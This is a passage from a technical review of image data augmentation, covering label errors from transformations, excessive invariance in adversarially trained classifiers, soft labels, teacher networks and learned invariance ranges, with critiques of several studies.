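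One such feature in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is a fair clue to an eight because an eight uses a lot of ink. Changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 hardly affects the count, since most pixels are close to black or white. But people don't recognise an eight by its amount of ink, and the clue would be less useful in a messier set of digits.

This suggests that augmentation could reduce excessive invariance. If the training data vary *x₂* at random, the classifier has to use *x₁*. To test this on digits, Tramèr and colleagues made ten randomly rotated and shifted copies of each training digit, attacked each copy with pixel changes, and trained on the most damaging result. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often than those trained against pixel changes alone. But the ones trained against large pixel changes still agreed with people less often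 than an ordinary network did.

The test probably overstates the benefit of augmentation, because the team had used the same kinds of rotation and shift to construct the altered digits. It also showed that the networks became less able to withstand both kinds of change at once as the limit on pixel changes grew. Rotated and shifted digits fill some of the gaps between classes, so pixel changes within a large enough limit can turn a copy of a three and a copy of an eight into the same picture. As with the sixes and nines, no network can fit both labels. If robust accuracy falls sharply when a developer adds harmless variation, the limit may therefore be too large.

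Another possible remedy is to train on the class-changed pictures with new labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) made such pictures with Tramèr's algorithm and used them either after ordinary adversarial training or together with it. There was a trade-off between resisting the two kinds of attack, and it depended on the training procedure. Choosing the new labels is also difficult, because the program's label can differ from what people see. The study compared labels from the program with labels from people.

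### From digits to photographs

One objection to this evidence is that it comes from handwritten digits. Even *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier study that found the same conflict on MNIST, acknowledges that the dataset is usually a poor choice for research on adversarial examples. The limits were also large. A change of 0.4 is 102 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8. But the defenders chose these limits themselves, and if they claim that a network withstands changes of 0.4, it should at least be tested on what such changes can do.

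Tramèr and colleagues expected the conflict to affect photographs once networks could withstand larger changes. They cite a 16-step change that made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and a study in which 25-step changes reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Some researchers were already training CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of up to 32 steps. These examples don't show that a limit of 8 steps is too high.

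Bartoldson and colleagues produced evidence on that question in 2024 by examining the failures of their record CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack made the network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures within the usual limit. Three members of the team named the object in each attacked picture and rated their confidence as low or high. Later they did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, also judged the attacked pictures.

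The team counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the network's 2,629 apparent failures (28%) were invalid, or 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class. These pictures clearly showed something else, such as a dog labelled "horse". Most of the others showed nothing clear.

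On the pictures that showed another class, the network changed its answer when the true class changed, so it was not excessively invariant. The benchmark marked these answers as errors, and a network that had kept answering "horse" would have scored higher. The study therefore shows that the standard test can reward excessive invariance at a limit of only 8 steps, though it does not measure how common such invariance is.

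### The revised score and its weaknesses

Removing the 727 invalid pictures leaves 9,273, of which the network classified 7,371 correctly, so its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimate for an average person, which assumes that people would get all of those 7,371 right, rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. The network still trails people by about 17 points, so wrong labels explain only part of its weakness.

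Three people is a very small sample, and all of them belonged to the team testing the idea. The validity rule partly offsets this, because one confident person was enough to keep a picture in the test. Adding GPT-4 helps less than adding another person would, because it named only 44% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with about 64% for the average team member.

Some of the pictures may have been unclear before the attack. The team members were 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions but misnamed roughly 11% of those too, which isn't surprising at 32 by 32 pixels. The attack must still account for most of the difference in accuracy, since the same people judged both versions.

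A less obvious weakness is that the team checked only the pictures the network got wrong. Some of the 7,371 it got "right" may also have lost or changed their class, and those would be the actual cases of excessive invariance. Leaving them in makes the revised score too high. If 300 of them were invalid, for example, removing them would lower the score from 79.5% to 78.8%.

The list of 727 pictures also depends on the network. AutoAttack makes different changes for each network it attacks, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite work showing that people are more easily fooled when the attacked network is robust. To compare two networks fairly, people would need to judge a new set of attacked pictures for each. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a framework for this kind of human evaluation, intended for attacks with no pixel limit. It does not use an older set of competition images, partly because some of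 them look edited even before they are attacked.

Training may cause the same problem. Bartoldson's team applied the ten-step attack used in adversarial training to a test picture of a horse, and the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. If the attack does this to a training picture, the network still trains on it as "horse", which teaches it to ignore a change of class. One picture doesn't show how often this happens, but some researchers already choose smaller limits to avoid it. *SORA* (2026), a study of faster adversarial training, reduced the limit to 3 steps for a set of greyscale tissue images to avoid accidentally changing their true labels.

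### Keeping the answer when people cannot

More recent work has returned to large changes. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed the fast gradient sign method to move a picture far from the original while keeping the loss for its label low, so that the network's answer stays the same. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, asked whether people can still recognise the object in such pictures. If the pictures no longer belong to any class, they fall outside Tramèr's definition of an invariance adversarial example, but the classifier makes a similar error by still naming an object that people can't see.

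Borji altered CIFAR-10 photographs by Euclidean distances of up to 16. A distance of 16 typically changes each colour value by about 74 steps out of 255. A ResNet-18 still classified all the altered photographs correctly, with nearly 100% confidence. Five people recognised 85% of the unaltered photographs, 63% at a distance of 5, and 8% at a distance of 16, where they usually answered "cannot tell". The 8% figure is one correct answer out of twelve, so only the general decline is reliable.

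Adversarial training did not help. A network with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary pixel attacks gave the same prediction after every heavy alteration, as the undefended network did. Monitoring for low confidence would not help either, and the two such detectors Borji tried flagged none of the pictures.

The program behind the 100% figure searched specifically for changes that would preserve the network's answer. The result shows that practically any photograph can be altered beyond recognition without changing that answer, but this doesn't mean the network ignores large changes in general. A second network, which the program had not targeted, classified 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures correctly, compared with only 14.5% when the changes were random noise of the same size.

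## Keeping labels correct while augmenting

The easiest way to avoid wrong labels is to check, before training, whether each transformation could turn a member of one class into a member of another. Ten classes give the developer only 90 cases to check per transformation (six into nine, nine into six and so on), but 1,000 classes give 999,000, so the developer has to concentrate on classes that differ only in orientation, colour, size or fine detail.

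This check can rule out mirroring for road signs, but it can't determine how strong a crop should be. People have to judge that by looking at altered pictures. The developer draws altered copies from the actual training program, hides their labels, and asks several people to name what each one shows or answer "cannot tell". The test should also include unaltered pictures, because people misname some of those too, as Bartoldson's team found. Only errors beyond that level count against the alteration.

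A random sample can easily miss a problem that affects one class. If a program rotates digits through the full circle, one in sixty copies will be a six within 30 degrees of upside down. A random sample of 100 copies has a 19% chance of containing none of these, while a sample of 100 rotated sixes would contain about 17. If people find no wrong labels in 300 copies of a class, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

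After training, the developer can find which classes need milder alterations by comparing the network's accuracy on each class with that of a network trained on milder ones, and by counting false positives, as Kirichenko's team did.

### Comparing policies by affinity and diversity

Developers also need a way to compare whole augmentation policies. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, propose two measures. Affinity is the change in accuracy when a network trained on unaltered pictures classifies altered ones:

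affinity = accuracy on altered validation pictures − accuracy on unaltered ones

If the network gets 90% of the unaltered pictures right and 72% of the altered ones, affinity is −18 percentage points. A value near zero means the alteration hardly changes the network's accuracy. Diversity is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation. The reasoning is that more varied pictures are harder to fit.

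The team measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither measure predicted accuracy well alone. When augmentations were similar on one measure, those that scored higher on the other generally gave better accuracy. Some useful augmentations had quite low affinity. For example, rotating half of the CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees gave an affinity below −15 points but raised test accuracy by more than 2 points. *DivAug* (2021) found a partial trade-off between the two measures and suggests that there may be a best balance.

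Neither measure distinguishes a wrong label from an unfamiliar picture. Affinity is based on agreement with the original label, so it falls as much when a network correctly reads an inverted six as "nine" as when it fails to recognise an inverted frog. Wrong labels also raise diversity, because contradictory labels keep the training loss high. Checking which wrong answers the network gives can help separate the two cases. If nearly all the errors on rotated sixes are "nine", a change of class is a likely cause, and people should check those copies first. If the errors are spread over many classes, the network is more likely to be brittle.

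Diversity also takes a lot of computation to measure, since it requires a full training run, after which the developer could just measure test accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge this and present diversity as a tool for understanding augmentation. Affinity needs only one ordinary network, so it is more practical for screening.

When the study's team altered each training picture once and trained on that fixed version, accuracy was nearly always lower than with ordinary training. Having people approve one altered copy of each picture, and then training on those copies alone, would therefore lose the benefit of augmentation. People have to approve a range of alterations, from which the program keeps drawing new copies.

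Turning every picture upside down throughout training lowered test accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so only for the first third of training gave slightly better accuracy than no augmentation. Finishing on unaltered pictures can therefore undo much of the harm. However, turning a photograph of a frog upside down doesn't change its correct label, so this experiment doesn't show that a network recovers equally well from wrong labels.

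### Lowering the label's confidence with strength

Instead of banning strong alterations, a developer can make the label less certain as the alteration gets stronger. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, do this for crops. Ordinary label smoothing takes a fixed amount of probability from the labelled class and spreads it over the others, whatever has happened to the picture. Soft Augmentation takes an amount *α* that depends on the strength *φ*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

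*α* = *φ^k*(1 − *p*_min)

The setting *k* controls the shape of the curve, and *p*_min is the confidence left at full strength, usually the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.1 for ten classes. With *k* = 2 and half strength, *α* is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the original class has a confidence of 0.775 and each of the nine other classes gets 0.025.

| Strength | Confidence removed | Labelled class | Each other class |
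|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.056 | 0.944 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For a crop, *φ* is the share of the picture outside the window. The curve roughly follows human performance. In a 2018 experiment by Hanlin Tang and colleagues with five classes, people stayed accurate until about half of an object was hidden, then got rapidly worse. The program can also multiply the picture's loss by the reduced confidence, so a nearly empty crop has little influence on training.

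The usual CIFAR crop shifts the window by at most 4 pixels, which keeps at least 77% of the picture. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained with this crop had an error of 20.8%. Allowing shifts of up to 16 pixels with unchanged labels raised the error by 2.2 points. With softened labels and loss weights, training could use shifts large enough to produce an occasional blank picture, and the error fell to 18.3%.

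Part of that gain doesn't depend on matching labels to crops, since ordinary label smoothing lowered the error to 19.5%, more than half of the improvement. On ImageNet, Soft Augmentation lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 22.6% to 21.7%, and to 21.3% when combined with RandAugment. The combination also raised accuracy from 3.4% to 19.0% when a square covered 80% of each test picture.

Softer labels should also make a network's confidence more honest. To measure this, Liu and colleagues sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

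calibration error = Σ_m (*n_m*/*n*) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Calibration error measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so a group of predictions with 90% average confidence and 85% accuracy contributes a gap of 5 points. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, Soft Augmentation and TrivialAugment together lowered the calibration error from 4.9% to 1.8%. The main comparison doesn't include a network trained with TrivialAugment alone, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the softer labels.

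The method applies one curve to every picture. Liu and colleagues point out that this can't be quite right, because a tiger is recognisable from a small patch of stripes, while a partly hidden cloak could be almost any garment. They propose curves that depend on the class or the individual picture, but did not test them.

### Random erasing, noise and TrivialAugment

Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, tested whether the idea works beyond crops. (Siedel also led the study that repainted generated pictures.) The team needed a curve for each transformation and tried several sources:

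- Human accuracy in earlier vision experiments, which covered hidden objects, noise, blur, contrast and rotation. The team reused the rotation curve for slanting and the contrast curve for brightness. Four of TrivialAugment's operations had no human data at all.
- The accuracy of a network on altered training pictures, where the network had never trained on that kind of alteration.
- Measures of similarity between the original and the altered picture. The team dropped these because none behaved sensibly for all transformations.
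- The simple formula above, with various settings.

Human data are the most direct evidence of when a picture loses its class, but these data came from other pictures and tasks. The rotation curve, for example, draws on a 1982 study of pattern recognition in pigeons and people and a 1985 study of mental rotation. Neither study can show the angle at which a particular CIFAR class becomes unclear.

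The team then trained Wide ResNets with one kind of augmentation at a time. Random erasing replaces a rectangle of the image with random values. The table shows how softening the labels changed clean accuracy (first) and corruption robustness (second), in percentage points averaged over five runs.

| Alteration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | +0.9 / −1.5 | +1.4 / −2.6 | +1.4 / −2.0 |
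| Random erasing | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.5 / +0.2 | −0.5 / +0.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | +0.5 / +1.3 | −0.2 / +0.4 | −0.1 / +0.1 |
| Noise everywhere | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.2 / −0.1 | −0.8 / +0.1 |

Only the soft crop reliably improved clean accuracy, but it made the networks more vulnerable to corruptions on all three datasets. Soft erasing gave a small gain on both CIFAR sets, and its advantage over ordinary erasing grew as the team erased larger areas more often. It did worse on Tiny ImageNet, possibly because the team reused settings tuned for CIFAR-100. Siedel and colleagues say that noise training tends to improve with soft labels, but clean accuracy fell in four of the six noise comparisons, and most of the differences are too small to separate from chance.

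With TrivialAugment, which draws from many kinds of operation, the benefit disappeared. The next table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Labels | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.2 | 62.6 | 65.4 | 31.0 |
| Fixed label smoothing | 80.3 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 32.6 |
| Human-vision curves | 80.2 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 30.2 |
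| Formula, *p*_min = 0.7 | 80.4 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 30.4 |
| Formula, *p*_min = chance | 79.7 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 26.4 |

The strongest softening lowered corruption robustness on Tiny ImageNet by 4.6 points. Most operations benefited from soft labels when the team used each operation alone, but the gains shrank as the team added more operations, and eventually became losses. Softening only the three operations that benefited most didn't help either.

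Siedel and colleagues suggest that varied alterations already prevent overfitting, so softer labels add little. They also suggest that very uncertain labels stop a network from learning to handle strong alterations. For example, training on a heavily darkened dog labelled "30% dog" does little to teach a network to recognise dogs in the dark. They recommend softening labels when one kind of alteration dominates training. Their own results include a partial exception, in which adding soft crops to unsoftened TrivialAugment raised clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 1.2 points, compared with 0.1 for ordinary crops.

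### Why an inverted six needs a different label

Spreading the lost confidence evenly suits a picture that has become unreadable, but it is wrong for one that now clearly belongs to another class. For a six rotated by 180 degrees, the formula gives every digit a probability of 10%, although a person would confidently call it a nine.

In the earlier calculation with half of the digits rotated, one nine-like picture in eight is an inverted six, so the best possible network gives such pictures a 12.5% probability of being a six. Giving the inverted sixes the even 10% labels instead reduces this error to about 1.3%. But the network then also assigns 1.3% to each of the other wrong digits, including threes and fives, which look nothing like the picture, and the probability of "nine" rises only from 87.5% to 88.8%. Relabelling the inverted sixes as nines would raise it to 100%.

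When a developer knows that a transformation turns one class into another, it is better to change the label outright or discard the copy. Liu and colleagues suggest using similar knowledge for pictures that become ambiguous. For example, the label for a heavily hidden truck could give more probability to other vehicles than to animals. They did not test this, and someone would have to specify which classes are likely to be confused under each transformation.

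### Asking a teacher network

A trained network can automatically supply labels that show which classes an altered picture could be confused with. The program alters a picture, runs a teacher network on the result, and trains the student network on the teacher's probabilities. Label Refinery, which Hessam Bagherinezhad and colleagues published in 2018, produces labels this way. A crop that shows only a wheel might get the label "70% wheel, 25% car", and a teacher trained on upright digits would probably label an inverted six as a nine.

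Teachers are often too confident for their smaller probabilities to be of much use. As *Data Augmentation using Random Image Cropping and Patching for Deep CNNs* (2018) explains, a common remedy is to compute the probabilities at a high temperature *T*:

*p_k* = exp(*z_k*/*T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*/*T*)

where *z_k* is the network's raw score for class *k*. With scores of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for aeroplane, the usual temperature of 1 gives 88%, 12% and 1%. A temperature of 4 gives 53%, 32% and 15%, so the student learns more about which wrong answers are nearly right.

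The teacher may make the same errors that augmentation is supposed to prevent. In tests by Engstrom's team, a standard ImageNet network lost more than 12 points of accuracy after one random rotation and shift. If such a network labels rotated training pictures, it will mislabel many that any person could still recognise, and the student will learn to repeat those errors. Attacked pictures make the problem worse, because a vulnerable teacher may give them exactly the labels the attacker wanted.

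A teacher trained with strong augmentation has the opposite problem. If it has learned to ignore half turns, it may label an upside-down six "six" rather than "nine" and pass this excessive invariance on to the student. A developer could compare teachers trained in different ways and have people check the pictures on which they disagree. This would miss errors the teachers share, so people would also need to check some of the pictures on which the teachers agree.

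Robust self-training, which Raghunathan's team analysed, has the teacher model label each image before augmentation, which avoids the errors a brittle teacher would make on altered images. The altered image keeps that label even if its true class has changed, so the method is safe only with alterations that preserve the true class.

### Learning the range from the data

The labels already in the training set hold some information about which transformations are safe. Augerino, the method that Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced, learns the range of each transformation together with the network's parameters. For rotation, the program draws an angle from −*θ* to *θ* and minimises

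E[*L(w, T(x), y)*] − *λθ*²

where *w* stands for the network's parameters, *T* for the random rotation and *λ* for a small positive setting. The first part is the usual loss on altered copies, and the second rewards a wider range. To make *θ* adjustable, the program writes each angle as *θ* times a random number between −1 and 1. It can then calculate how the loss would change if *θ* were slightly larger, as it does for any other parameter. With several transformations, each gets its own range. The classifier also averages its predictions over a few random copies of the picture.

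The reward is needed to make *θ* grow, because widening a safe range doesn't lower the training loss. The reward should increase *θ* until rotations start to change labels and the loss goes up. Benton and colleagues give the example of sixes and nines. If the two digits are the same shape turned by 180 degrees, and the originals are upright, the classes begin to overlap once *θ* passes 90 degrees, so the range should stop there.

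The team tested the method on other tasks:

- On MNIST digits that already had random orientations, it learned to rotate through nearly the full circle and reached 98.9% accuracy.
- On pictures of two video game characters, where the label gave both the character and whether it was upright or upside down, safe rotations went up to 45 degrees. Augerino learned approximately that range, whether it started too wide or too narrow.
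- On photographs of faces where the label was the angle itself, it reduced the range almost to zero.

On CIFAR-10, it reached 93.8% accuracy with four copies of each picture, compared with 92.6% for standard augmentation. With one copy it reached 92.2%, so the gain depended on the extra computation.

These are good tests of whether the range stops, but they don't include upright sixes and nines, which are a harder case because only two of the ten classes conflict. Suppose the other eight digits stay recognisable at every angle and the network fits the data as well as possible. The table compares the rise in average loss with the reward for two of the *λ* values that Benton and colleagues used. The reward is calculated with *θ* in radians, and lower totals are better.

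| Range in either direction | Loss from confusing 6 and 9 | Total, *λ* = 0.01 | Total, *λ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | −0.025 | −0.123 |
| 120° | 0.069 | +0.025 | −0.150 |
| 180° | 0.139 | +0.040 | −0.355 |

With *λ* = 0.01, the best range is 90 degrees, as intended. With *λ* = 0.05, the full circle has the lowest total, even though it makes sixes and nines indistinguishable. Training might still stop near 90 degrees, since it moves in small steps and the loss rises steeply just past that point. But the calculation casts doubt on the team's finding that *λ* hardly matters, at least when few classes conflict. With 1,000 classes and one conflicting pair, the loss from confusing them would be a hundred times smaller.

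Another weakness of Augerino is that it uses the same range for every class. If the range stops at 90 degrees for sixes, it also stops there for zeros, even though a zero is still a zero at any angle. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) tries to fix this by using a separate range for each class.

Augerino also cannot detect when a transformation is safe but useless. An upside-down frog keeps its label, so the loss may not stop the range of rotations from widening, even if the classifier will only be used on upright frogs.

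A network with built-in rotation symmetry gives the same answer at every angle, so it has nothing to learn about rotation. This helps when orientation never matters. On the randomly rotated digits, the only better result that Benton and colleagues knew of came from such a network. But the symmetric network in their comparison could not tell upright characters from inverted ones, and it failed to predict the angle of a face. It would have to guess on printed sixes and nines, however many correct labels it trained on. A network can avoid this problem by passing orientation on to its final layer, as one of the designs from Hölzl's team does.

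### Editing a picture without losing the object

The newest approach changes the labelled object itself while trying to keep its class. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMixup*, published in July, describe the following procedure:

1. A simple detector marks the regions of a training picture that stand out, and the program picks patches there, half or a quarter as wide as the picture.
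2. A generative model edits each patch according to an instruction, changing its texture, lighting or style.
3. A trained classifier names the edited patch. If the name differs from the picture's label, the program discards the edit.
4. The program blends in 20% of a fractal, rotates the marked region by up to 30 degrees and blurs the rest of the patch.
5. It enlarges the patches to full size and blends their average with the original picture, in random proportions.

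The result keeps the original label at full confidence. During training, the program alternates at random between this procedure and three older ones, including mixup and CutMix. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent. AdAutoMix, from 2024, learns how to mix pictures. S²-FracMix is the team's earlier method, which makes no generative edits.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | AdAutoMix | S²-FracMix | InstructMixup |
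|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.04 | 82.32 | 82.74 | 82.94 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.83 | 78.04 | 78.54 | 78.74 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 77.68 | 80.88 | 81.84 | 82.04 |
| Aircraft, ResNet-18 | 80.23 | 81.73 | 82.81 | 83.01 |
| Cars, ResNet-18 | 86.32 | 89.19 | 90.56 | 90.76 |

Islam and colleagues also report that the error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise fell from 29.1% to 23.6%. S²-FracMix already provided most of the improvement in clean accuracy, so the generative edits add little. Their gains are also strangely regular. In the paper's main comparison of 20 combinations of dataset and network, InstructMixup beats its predecessor by exactly 0.20 points in 18 cases and exactly 0.30 in the other two. Separate training runs would normally give more varied differences, so these figures need independent confirmation.

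The evidence that the labels stay correct is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The paper reports no test in which people labelled the edited pictures. Its evidence is the classifier's check and a few printed examples in which the team says the object is unmistakable. The mathematical analysis adds no further evidence because it assumes that the edits preserve the label, an assumption the paper justifies with the same check.

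That check has the weaknesses of any teacher network. It is least reliable for similar classes, where, as Islam and colleagues note, a bar on a bird's wing or the pattern of a car's grille may decide the class. The editor changes these details. Islam and colleagues also write that switching off the check does the most damage on such datasets, but they give no figures for this or for the share of edits that the classifier rejects.

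The check also comes too early, because the program adds the fractal, the rotation and the blur after the classifier has approved the patch, and nothing examines the final picture. In about one case in five, the original contributes less than 20% of the blend. The rest is enlarged patches, and a patch a quarter as wide as the picture covers only a sixteenth of its area. A patch from a car could then look like a wheel, as it does after a tight crop. To measure how often the class survives, a bird specialist could name a few hundred of the final pictures, along with the unedited originals, without seeing their labels.
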